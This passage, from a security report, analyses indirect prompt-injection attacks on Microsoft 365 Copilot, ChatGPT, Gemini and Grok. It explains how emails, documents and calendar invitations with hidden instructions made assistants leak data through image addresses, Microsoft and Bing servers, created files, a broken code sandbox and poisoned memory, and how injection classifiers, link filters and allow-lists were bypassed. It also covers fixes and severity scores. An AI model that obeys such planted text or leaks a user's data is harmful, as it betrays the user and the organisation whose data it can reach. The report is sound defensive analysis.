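| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
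| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

Many of the planted instructions are from website owners who don't want AI companies to copy their pages. These instructions try to spoil the copy or tell AI systems to keep out. Most of the planted instructions have little to do with stealing from users. In the Common Crawl part of the set, about 81% came from the site's own operator. Only 220 instructions, under 2%, were in comments or similar contributions from visitors.

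The category closest to a false email summary is promotion. It includes 1,040 instructions to promote content or products, 502 to give only positive reviews and 48 to favour a job candidate. Another 542 told the AI to cite a page as a source, but these came from only two hosts. One person with a template can fill hundreds of pages, so the number of hosts is a better guide to how many people do this than the number of instructions.

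These results don't measure how many hostile emails exist. Common Crawl contains no private mail, and people who send email have different motives from people who run websites. A shop owner might put nonsense instructions on his pages to keep AI crawlers away, but he has no similar reason to email them to strangers.

### Which attempts worked, and who lost anything

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they had collected would work. For each of 100 instructions chosen at random, they asked 13 models to summarise a page that contained it. Each page came in four forms, from plain extracted text to the complete server response. Across 5,200 attempts, the models followed the planted instruction 81 times, or 1.6%.

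Models obeyed most often when they received the page as plain text, in 3.9% of attempts, compared with 1.1% for the page's HTML code, 1.1% for a structured snapshot and 0.2% for the full server response. Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, as it does with white text in a shared document, and the same probably applies to email. But the rates for the longer forms are low partly because some inputs were too long and the model failed altogether, which happened in about a fifth of attempts with HTML and a quarter of those with the full response.

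Small models did worst, at 8% on plain text, while the other groups ranged from 2.4% to 3.4%. The two commercial models followed 5 instructions in 800 attempts across all four forms. They also recognised the injection most often, in about 25% of attempts. But in six cases across the study, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These success rates are low, but most of the instructions were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the full collection. Their writers had generally not adapted them to a particular assistant. Permiso did adapt its text, and it got both Copilot and ChatGPT to produce false alerts. An attacker who can send the same email to many people also doesn't need a high success rate. However, the models in the study had no tools or filters, so its figures may overstate the risk in a well-defended product.

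There is even less evidence of loss. Mascellino's account of the Barracuda campaign does not name a victim or report any stolen money. Microsoft listed the Copilot summary flaw as "not exploited", based on what it knew when it published the entry.

Some reports of payment fraud through AI assistants describe demonstrations rather than actual crimes. In August 2026, Barracuda presented a case at the Black Hat security conference in which attackers used Microsoft Copilot for business email compromise, the use of a work email account to commit fraud. Underhill (2026), in *Barracuda Details AI-Powered BEC Attack*, explains that this was a proof of concept and that it started from an employee account the attackers already controlled. The assistant helped them work faster. The case is therefore not evidence that anyone lost money or that a stranger's message steered a victim's assistant.

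A real loss could also be difficult to recognise. Barracuda's two-part email could infect someone who read it and opened the attachment, even if no assistant was involved. To show that the hidden instruction caused the infection, an investigator would need the summary the victim saw and evidence that she opened the file because of it. In the invoice example, the company might discover months later that it had paid the wrong account, and the employee might remember only that the change was on her task list.

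## Data theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot, from EchoLeak to ReLeak

A false summary does harm only if the user acts on it. To steal data, an attacker needs a way to get it out, and an early attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot still relied on the user to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox for sensitive information and hide what it found in that link, which Copilot included in its answer. The flaw came to light in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

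EchoLeak, a year later, did not need the click. Researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found it. Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim in September 2025, and the team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published ReLeak, three further attacks on Copilot that each again began with a single email.

### What EchoLeak could reach

The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email to an employee whose company used Copilot. The email needed no attachment and could come from any address. Copilot could read the employee's mailbox, Teams chats, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. It could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so the attacker had to extract the data through the answer Copilot displayed.

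The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the message. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains that the team wrote the email to match questions on a range of common workplace subjects. He reports that Copilot retrieved it for various topics but gives no retrieval rate. The team could not calculate one in advance because it did not know how Copilot's search worked internally.

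This makes EchoLeak a grade 2 attack, or grade 3 if she had asked for a summary of her recent emails. The victim did not have to open or click anything, but an employee who never used Copilot was not exposed. Ravia's statement that the attack did not depend on any specific behaviour by the victim is therefore too broad.

Once Copilot had read the email, it followed the planted instructions and picked out sensitive information. According to Ravia, this could be anything in the model's context: the whole chat history, files and messages that Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and their organisation. One successful attack therefore gave the attacker selected information from one conversation, not a copy of the mailbox. That information could still include a password or the terms of a deal.

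Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of the confused deputy problem.

### Four protections, and how each failed

Microsoft had not left Copilot undefended. The email and the stolen data had to pass several checks.

**The injection classifier.** Microsoft screens incoming text with a classifier meant to stop planted instructions, which it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), before they reach the language model. The classifier let the EchoLeak email through because the instructions read like a request to the employee. Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples, since injections can cover any subject in any tone or language. Reddy and Gujral believe the classifier would have caught a cruder instruction. They did not test this, but it fits with Permiso's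 later finding that Copilot refused short emails with obvious instructions.

Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers because such links can leak data. A web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and the site's server records the full address of each request. If Copilot put a secret in that text, clicking the link would send the secret to the server. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one, so the team could already steal data from a user who clicked.

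**Limits on image sources.** Browsers load images without waiting for a click, so the team had Copilot include an image whose address contained the secret. They wrote the address in a form that the link filter again missed. At first, the next protection blocked the image. Copilot's web page gave the browser a list of sites it could load images from, known as a Content Security Policy, and the attacker's server was not on the list.

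Ravia reproduces the list, which had nearly 30 entries. Some covered every address under a domain, including all of SharePoint, where Microsoft's customers have their own sites. The team looked for a permitted service that would fetch an outside address on request. The first one it found, in SharePoint, worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The second, in Teams, required no action from the victim. The browser contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server passed the request, with the secret in it, to the attacker.

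Copilot normally lists the items it used for an answer. The text planted in the email made Copilot leave that email out of the list, so the employee saw an answer with what looked like a broken image and nothing linking the answer to a stranger's message.

The image limits came closest to stopping the attack. The team had to find a way through Microsoft's own services, and a shorter list of allowed services might have left no way through. Reddy and Gujral also expect strict image limits to block this kind of theft, but they don't expect labels on untrusted text to be enough on their own. They analyzed published material and ran no experiments.

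### The first of its kind?

Fortune (2025), which had the story in advance, called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) made much the same claim. Willison (2025) instead described it as an extended version of thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products, and as another case of the lethal trifecta.

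Both descriptions are defensible. Planted text had already made assistants, including Copilot, put private data into links. Ravia claims less than the headlines do, saying that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the hostile item or gave the attacker only a restricted kind of data. EchoLeak had neither limitation. Reddy and Gujral go too far when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, unless they exclude the 2024 Copilot attack because it needed a click.

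### How Microsoft handled EchoLeak

Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft began to limit the problem in April and completed a fix on its own servers in May. On 11 June, the day Aim released its research, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with the score of 9.3 discussed earlier.

exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's notice. Microsoft wrote that it had fully mitigated the flaw, that users had nothing to do, and that it was publishing the entry for transparency. It marked the flaw as not exploited. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

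Before the fix, customers had no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, to the best of the team's knowledge. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft later began to strip some links and images from outside content, and added options to exclude outside messages from the material Copilot uses in certain contexts. Excluding messages addresses the cause more directly, because Copilot cannot follow instructions in an email it never reads. It also makes Copilot less useful to someone who wants to know what a supplier wrote last week.

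### ReLeak's three exits

Simonovich presented the new attacks in *ReLeak* (2026), a year and a half after EchoLeak. The first half of each attack was nearly the same as EchoLeak's. An outside email with planted instructions sat unread in the inbox until the employee made a normal request and Copilot retrieved it. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), which draws on a report by the news site BleepingComputer, confirms that the victim did not have to open the message, click anything or approve a permission. All three attacks are therefore grade 2, like EchoLeak.

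The attacks differed in how the data left.

Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically loaded the image through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's servers forwarded the request to the attacker. EchoLeak used Teams in a similar way.

Copilot can now produce Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint. In one attack, it created a file containing a link with confidential data in the address, and Microsoft's servers contacted that address while processing the stored file in the background. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Because the request came from Microsoft's servers, her employer would probably not have seen it by monitoring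 her computer.

**The code sandbox.** Copilot has a code interpreter that writes and runs Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, and according to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic can enter or leave it. Cato's researchers got around this restriction, and the code sent confidential data to an outside server without needing a browser or a Microsoft service to fetch a web address.

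The same interpreter is available to custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

A team at the security company Rubrik also reported a problem with the sandbox. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published on 6 August, describes an attack that began when the user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker could then send prompts into the user's session, read the replies and decide what to ask next. The team calls this a sandbox escape. It is a grade 3 attack, because the user had asked about the hostile file. The two teams may have found different weaknesses, but their reports make it harder to treat the failure of the sandbox as a single oversight.

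### Fixes and ratings

Cato reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) lists the date of each fix.

| Exit | CVE number | Fixed in 2026 | Microsoft's CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 8.6, raised from 7.4 |
| Link in a created file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | No confirmed score at publication |
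| Image fetched through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | No confirmed score at publication |

Microsoft closed the sandbox exit within four to seven weeks of the report. Fixing the other two took 12 to 16 weeks, about as long as fixing EchoLeak. Microsoft made all the fixes on its own servers and again told customers in its advisory that they didn't need to do anything. This spared customers work but made them dependent on Microsoft's timetable.

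At publication, two of the three CVE entries were still "reserved", meaning each had a number but no full record. Only the sandbox flaw had a public rating. Faisal reports that Microsoft rated it "Critical", although its CVSS score of 8.6 falls in the "high" range, which ends at 8.9. Microsoft also assigns its own severity labels, which do not always match the CVSS ranges.

The increase from 7.4 to 8.6 may reflect the question of what counts as user interaction. Suppose that an attacker can exploit a flaw easily over the network and without an account, that the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component, and that the flaw exposes confidential data but does not let the attacker change or disrupt anything. CVSS 3.1 then gives

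1.08 × (3.99 + 2.84) → 7.4 if the attack requires user interaction,

1.08 × (3.99 + 3.89) → 8.6 if it does not.

The first number in each bracket measures the damage, and the second measures how easy the flaw is to exploit. CVSS rounds the result up to one decimal place. Microsoft may therefore have first counted the employee's request to Copilot as user interaction and later decided that it was not. This is only a plausible explanation, because other scoring changes could produce the same two totals.

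### Did each new ability become a new exit?

Faisal relays Cato's interpretation of the three attacks: as Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, each ability gave attackers another way to steal data. If this is right, buyers should be more cautious with every new feature, regardless of what Microsoft has fixed in the meantime.

The use of images to send data out does not support the claim well. Copilot could already display images in January 2025, when EchoLeak relied on them, and Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia printed. SearchLeak, the one-click attack mentioned earlier, also sent data out through Bing before Cato's attack did. According to *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), the attack could expose sign-in codes, emails and meeting details. TechRadar reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 10 out of 10 and patched it in June 2026.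 Cato reported its own Bing attack on or after 29 July, so the June patch evidently had not closed every route through Bing.

An independent researcher's findings suggest that poor upkeep, which can cause problems even when a company adds no new features, also played a part. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reports that the lists of permitted sites in several versions of Copilot included test environments and entries apparently added by individual employees. The researcher concluded that the lists were unlikely to reliably prevent data theft.

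Sending data out through files fits Cato's claim much better. EchoLeak had to send its data out through Copilot's on-screen answer. Once Copilot could create documents, an attacker could also put the data in a file, and Microsoft's background processing would send it out. That processing was harmless as long as outsiders could not influence what the files contained.

Copilot's added ability to run code also gave the attacker a way to get data out, but only because the sandbox's isolation failed. Microsoft had anticipated this danger and designed the sandbox without a connection to the outside.

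Cato's account fits only two of the three attacks, so the word "each" is too strong. Researchers publish the ways of getting data out that work, so a proper test of the claim would need a list of everything Microsoft added to Copilot between the two disclosures, including features that Cato or others tried and failed to exploit. Cato also sells protection for AI systems, which gives it a commercial interest in the broader claim.

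In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and two of the ReLeak attacks, a Microsoft server made the final request to the attacker's address. Copilot's defences treated Microsoft's services as safe destinations, although some of those services would contact any address they received. An attacker could therefore gain a new way to send data out whenever Microsoft added such a service or put one on the permitted list, even if Copilot stayed the same. The sandbox attack is the exception, since the code contacted the outside server directly.

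### The injection classifier's record

Cato's other complaint is that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak in stopping such instructions from getting in. Antipov reports that Microsoft had changed its defences since then, but Copilot could still treat text from an untrusted source as part of its task. According to Faisal, Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks.

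Counting EchoLeak, all four attacks got past them. The researchers published only the versions that succeeded, so this count does not give a detection rate. Antipov explains that Cato used AI agents, under human direction, to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Copilot therefore refused some attempts, but Antipov does not report how many. The classifier may stop a large share of careless attacks and still fail against someone who can keep trying. A criminal with a Copilot licence could presumably experiment in the same way on a test account, then send the victim only the version that worked.

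The published fixes for ReLeak each block one route for getting data out, through the sandbox, created files or Bing. They are not evidence that Copilot has become better at recognising an instruction from a stranger, and the next team to find another route may be able to start with much the same kind of email.

### No known victims

Nobody has reported that criminals used either EchoLeak or ReLeak. For ReLeak, Antipov and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), another summary of BleepingComputer's report, attribute this statement to Cato. The introduction to Faisal's article attributes it to Microsoft, but the article itself names Cato. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", which could suggest that real attacks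 were under way, but the "hackers" were Cato's researchers.

The assurance about EchoLeak is stronger because it came from Microsoft, which runs the servers and can examine their records. Cato can report only what it has seen or heard. Even Microsoft might have trouble recognising a theft afterwards. Nexo Causal suggests that an investigator would have to match the outside email, the employee's request to Copilot and the outgoing request that carried the data. This would require Copilot's answers, a record of what it had searched and the browser's traffic. For the file exit, the browser's traffic would not show the theft, and the outgoing request could come several minutes after the employee had finished with Copilot.

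## Data theft through Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok

In one of the ReLeak attacks, Microsoft's own servers sent out the stolen data, so the victim's employer would probably not have seen it leave. Researchers had found a similar way to get data out of ChatGPT more than a year earlier, and others have taken private data from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The hostile text got in by much the same routes each time, but the ways the data left varied more.

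### Requests from the provider's own servers

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, spends 5 to 30 minutes reading web pages and any accounts the user has connected, then writes a report. It opens the pages from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a single email could make the agent leak the contents of an inbox by opening pages this way.

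The researchers connected the agent to a Gmail account and let it browse the web. They then sent the account an ordinary-looking work email containing instructions that its formatting could hide from a reader. When the user asked for research on that day's emails, the agent read the malicious email along with a genuine one from human resources. It sent an employee's name and address from the genuine email to the researchers' server, without asking for approval or showing the user anything.

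The agent could have looked for anything else in the mailbox. Radware expects the same attack to work through Google Drive, Outlook, Teams and other connectors, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

ShadowLeak is a grade 3 attack because the user had to connect her mailbox, start Deep Research and point it at her emails. Radware's chief technology officer, David Aviv, overstated the case when he said, "There is no user action required," in The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

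ChatGPT at first refused plain requests to send personal data and treated the unfamiliar web address as suspicious. Radware kept revising the email, helped by seeing part of ChatGPT's reasoning, until the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests. Radware does not give the number of tests, and the 100% figure covers only the final version of the email.

A company's web filters and browser policies do not apply to a request that goes from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, so a business customer would depend on OpenAI's records to discover a theft. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions logs that show administrators app usage and shared data, but an investigator would still have to recognise one page visit among many as the theft. Radware found that OpenAI restricted the addresses of images in ChatGPT's answers but placed no comparable limits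 on the pages the agent could open.

Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to The Record that the report had come through the company's bug bounty programme. Radware had not seen anyone exploit the flaw.

### ZombieAgent and ChatGPT's memory

Less than two months after that fix, Radware reported a way around it. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, so it could no longer attach stolen data to one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that data could still get out through addresses ChatGPT left unchanged.

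The basic attack again began with an email and took effect when the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, so it is also grade 3. The data it could reach included mail and files in connected services such as Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, as well as the user's chat history and the personal details ChatGPT had stored.

ChatGPT keeps those details in a feature called memory, which is on by default and carries information from one chat to the next. In a version of the attack that Radware designed to last, the user gave ChatGPT a file from the attacker, and ChatGPT copied hidden instructions from it into memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in a new chat.

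The user had to handle the hostile file only in the first step. After that, any question could trigger the theft, and deleting the file would not have stopped it. This later stage is closer to grade 2. OpenAI had anticipated part of the problem and tried to keep memory and connectors separate within a chat, but the separation worked in only one direction.

Memory also allowed harm without any exit channel. Radware altered a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave misleading health advice.

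In another version, ChatGPT passed on email addresses from the inbox, and the researchers' server sent the same hostile email to each address. Greshake and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that a worm could spread between mail assistants. Because the server sent the emails, ChatGPT did not need permission to send mail, and limiting it to read-only access would not have stopped the spread.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, the platform that handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack four days later, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the report. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a public index or the user supplied it.

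Goodin (2026), in *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, sees a familiar cycle in which a company blocks one specific attack and researchers get past the block with a small change. Radware's Pascal Geenens told Goodin that such guardrails are a "quick fix". Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a reason to say this, but its two reports are good evidence for the point.

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports a grade 3 attack in which an outsider could obtain a user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and chat prompts when the user asked Grok to summarise a prepared web page. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* says the attack could expose only prompts from the current conversation. Adversa told xAI about the attack on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Gridinsoft found no public confirmation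 of a fix.

### Shared documents and company search

Images are an older route for data theft than Deep Research. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported to OpenAI in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data by displaying an image. He also told Microsoft, which restricted images in Bing Chat that May. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI added a check on image addresses in December 2023 but left it out of some places, including the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone. Rehberger also found ways to bypass the check.

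Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* showed in 2025 that invisible text in a document could make ChatGPT leak data from a user's connected accounts. When the user uploaded the document and asked for a summary, ChatGPT instead searched her Google Drive for API keys, which programs use to log in to online services, and put them in the address of an image. Her browser sent the keys to the attacker when it loaded the image.

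OpenAI's check blocked the first attempt because it classed the researchers' server as unsafe. The researchers then used an image on Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, which the check accepted, and read the keys in the storage account's request log. Similarly, the Copilot attacks succeeded because the defence approved requests based on the site, and the attacker could also use an approved site.

Zenity Labs calls the attack "0click", while Radware calls its own file attack "one-click", although in both the victim gives ChatGPT a file and asks for help with it. Both are grade 3 on this report's scale. Users have a better chance of avoiding these attacks than ones sent by email, because they can decline to upload a stranger's document.

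Another version of the attack removes that choice. The Decoder reports that the document only had to be in the victim's Drive, for instance because somebody had shared it with her. Asking the assistant to summarise her last meeting with a colleague then triggered the attack, which makes it grade 2. An employer that blocks file sharing from unknown domains would stop an outsider from delivering the document this way, but not an employee with a grudge. Zenity points out that an insider could plant text in every file they can edit.

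Zenity's write-up gives no date for a report to OpenAI or for a fix. Rehberger writes that OpenAI strengthened its address check around August 2025, but he does not say whether this stopped AgentFlayer.

Company search tools collect much more data in one place. Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, can answer an employee's question from Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs and other sources her company has connected. In June 2025 the security company Noma found a flaw in Gemini Enterprise that it named GeminiJack. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that an outsider could plant instructions in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. The instructions took effect when an employee's routine search retrieved the item. The data was then sent out in the address of an image, as in AgentFlayer.

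GeminiJack is a grade 2 attack because the employee's search could be unrelated to the attack. The attacker could potentially reach all the emails, calendars and documents that the search could access. Sasi Levi of Noma said in TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* that the exfiltration channel could carry even long emails in the company's tests.

Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, writes that millions of users "were affected". At most, that is the number of people who might have been exposed. Noma demonstrated how a theft would work, but the demonstration doesn't suggest that criminals had stolen anything from millions of people.

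Noma told Google about the flaw on the day it found it. Google confirmed receipt in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, and had fixed the flaw by November. Noma published its findings on 8 December.

Google changed how Gemini Enterprise retrieves material and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a search-building tool with the same weakness. These changes affect what reaches the model and how. Google did not disclose the details, so it is hard to tell whether it also restricted the images.

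### Data written where the attacker can read it

An assistant that can create or edit things may leak data by writing the data into something the attacker can open, such as a shared file or a calendar event, without contacting an outside server.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo demonstrated data theft through Gemini and Google Calendar. The attacker sent an ordinary invitation with instructions for Gemini in its description. Aviatrix, a network security company, explains that when the user asked Gemini about her schedule, it summarised her meetings, including private ones. Gemini then put the summary in a new event that the attacker could see. *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt* (Willing, 2026) notes that the user had not clicked a link. She had asked about the calendar that held the invitation, so the attack is grade 3.

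A summary of someone's meetings can be sensitive even without any documents. It might reveal that two companies are negotiating, or that an employee has an appointment with a lawyer.

For the attack to work, the invitation had to reach the calendar, which depends on the settings described earlier, and Gemini had to be able to create events as well as read them. The attacker also had to be able to see the new event, which depended on the calendar's sharing settings and the event's guest list. These conditions are ordinary, and the attacker did not have to get a web address past any filter. In Google's systems, the theft would have looked much like Gemini adding a meeting at the user's request.

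The attack left an unexplained calendar event, which is easier for the user to notice than a page visit on OpenAI's servers. But the attacker could have read the event before the user found it.

The planted text was also hard to recognise. In *Researchers Show How Calendar Invites Can Be Weaponized in Google Gemini*, Doyle (2026) reports that a team led by Liad Eliyahu discovered the attack, which relied entirely on natural language. Gemini's defences failed to stop it. Users normally ask for meeting summaries and new events, so a filter that looks for suspicious requests has little to distinguish the attack from ordinary use. Nassi and colleagues had already used invitations to manipulate Gemini in 2025, so Google knew about this method.

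Google verified Miggo's finding and added mitigations, according to the news site CyberInsider. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Google changed how Gemini reads invitations, its ability to create events, or both.

*Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI's help page for its strictest security setting, treats writing through an app as a way for data to leak. It rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk. It rates writing through a trusted app as high risk if the administrator cannot be sure who will see the result, and recommends against allowing it. A calendar that outsiders can see would fall into that category.

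### Which exits the vendors closed

These vendors have stopped most of the specific attacks, but public evidence suggests that none has completely closed any route for stealing data in its standard product.

| Exit | Attack | Reported | Fixed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages opened by OpenAI's servers | ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Narrowed, until ZombieAgent got around the fix |
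| Pages opened by OpenAI's servers | ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Narrowed further |
| Images in ChatGPT's answers | AgentFlayer | No date given | No date given | Narrowed |
| Images in Gemini Enterprise | GeminiJack | June 2025 | By November 2025 | Attack stopped, effect on the exit unclear |
| New calendar events | Miggo's attack on Gemini | By January 2026 | By January 2026 | Attack mitigated, effect on the exit unclear |
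| Grok's access to outside sites | Adversa's attack | 3 June 2026 | No fix confirmed | Open on 19 August 2026 |

OpenAI has explained its approach in the most detail. According to its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), OpenAI checks the exact address rather than relying on a list of trusted sites, because a trusted site may forward a request somewhere else. A separate program collects addresses from the public web without access to anyone's conversations. If an address is already in that collection, it probably doesn't contain a user's secret, so ChatGPT can open it automatically. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the check also covers Deep Research, the agent that ShadowLeak exploited.

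This check would have blocked both ShadowLeak and the Azure image in AgentFlayer, because the stolen data made each address new. Rehberger calls it a significant improvement but "not a solved problem". An attacker can still leak small amounts of information through addresses that are already public, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. Rehberger also doubts that every team at OpenAI will remember to apply the check to every new feature, after a similar omission in the Mac and iPhone apps.

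When a link fails the check, the user may see a warning that it could contain information from her conversation, and have to decide whether to open it. An attack that used to need no click then needs one. Some people will click anyway, which OpenAI gives as a reason for keeping such warnings rare.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through a web address. It doesn't cover an assistant that writes data into a shared calendar or document.

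Anthropic lets Claude's page-fetching tool open only addresses that the user entered or that a search returned, but Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in this design. The security company Tenable noticed that Google's Gemini no longer handled images and links in the way that had once made data theft easy, so its researchers looked for another way to get data out. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports three findings, including one in Gemini's browsing feature. When Noma tested Gemini Enterprise, Google either had not yet restricted images in Gemini or had not extended the restrictions to Gemini Enterprise.

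ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode comes closest to blocking data theft through web requests. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It turns off Deep Research and limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT may also stop displaying images in its answers. These limits apply whether or not the model recognises an attack. ShadowLeak could not have started with the mode on, because it depended on Deep Research.

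The protection disables some of the features users are most likely to want, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most people. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically turn off every connected app, so an administrator could leave a calendar app enabled through which data could be stolen. Memory also stays on, so planted instructions could presumably still distort answers. OpenAI warns that data could still be stolen through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

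The security company Check Point found a flaw in a ChatGPT feature that previews web pages. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), it let an attacker take chat data even with Lockdown Mode on, and in the desktop app the theft needed no click. The hostile content could arrive in a shared chat or a custom version of ChatGPT, so the victim would usually have had to open one that the attacker had made. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point's findings became public in November.

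## Actions taken in the user's name

An assistant that can only read may leak what it reads or mislead its user. If it can also act, instructions in a stranger's message may cause it to delete a meeting, open a window or change a password. The calendar or smart-home service receives a valid request from the user's own account, so it has no basis for rejecting it.

An attacker also needs less to act in the user's name than to steal data. Theft, which Willison's lethal trifecta describes, requires private data and a way to send it out. To delete a meeting, an attacker needs only text that the assistant will read and a tool that deletes meetings. The limits on images and links that blocked several thefts from Copilot and ChatGPT would not prevent the deletion. Some actions, such as turning on a light, are easy to reverse, but a user cannot take back a phishing message once her friends have read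 it.

### What a planted invitation could do through Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, published in August 2025, Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini web app, Gemini mobile app and Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most of the demonstrations, the hostile text was the title of a calendar invitation, and it took effect after the user asked about upcoming events. This is grade 3. The researchers call it a "1/2-click" attack because the user has to ask something, but most people check their calendar or email several times a day.

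Google had tried to stop one part of Gemini from triggering another. Only the central model could start a specialised agent, and each agent did not share its working material. But the agents had to return their results to the central model, and the calendar agent's results included the invitation's title. In many of the attacks, Gemini answered the user's question about the calendar, then acted when the user sent a harmless reply such as "thanks".

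The researchers sorted the attacks into five classes.

| Class | What happened or could happen |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini read abuse aloud or promoted an investment during one conversation |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Gemini could store false information and use it in later conversations |
| Tool misuse | The calendar agent deleted or added events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Text from the calendar made the Google Home agent switch on a boiler or lights, or open windows |
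| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opened the web browser or Zoom on the user's phone |

The last class worked only on Android, where Gemini could launch other apps and so use permissions that Google had never given to Gemini itself. For example, Gemini opened a link to the researchers' Zoom meeting, and because Zoom already had access to the camera, the phone began streaming video of the user. This worked with an email as well as an invitation. By opening a web page, Gemini revealed the phone's approximate location and started a file download. It also leaked the titles of six meetings and, in a separate test, the subject of an email.

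Nassi and colleagues count 14 attack scenarios and say they filmed all of them. Their descriptions support a slightly lower number, because they present phishing and a self-spreading email as extensions of other demonstrations and rely on earlier work by Rehberger for false information in Gemini's memory.

### How they arrived at 73%

To rate the attacks, the researchers adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. They scored the impact of each attack on the user's money, daily activities, safety and privacy, and kept the worst of the four ratings. They then scored how easy the attack was on six factors, from 0 to 3, and took the average. For most of the attacks the calculation was

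(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5.

The numbers stand for, in order, ordinary equipment, the skills of a computer science graduate, freedom to attack at any time, knowledge of only the victim's email address, less than a day of preparation, and a triggering action that users perform often. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". A table then combines likelihood with impact to give the risk.

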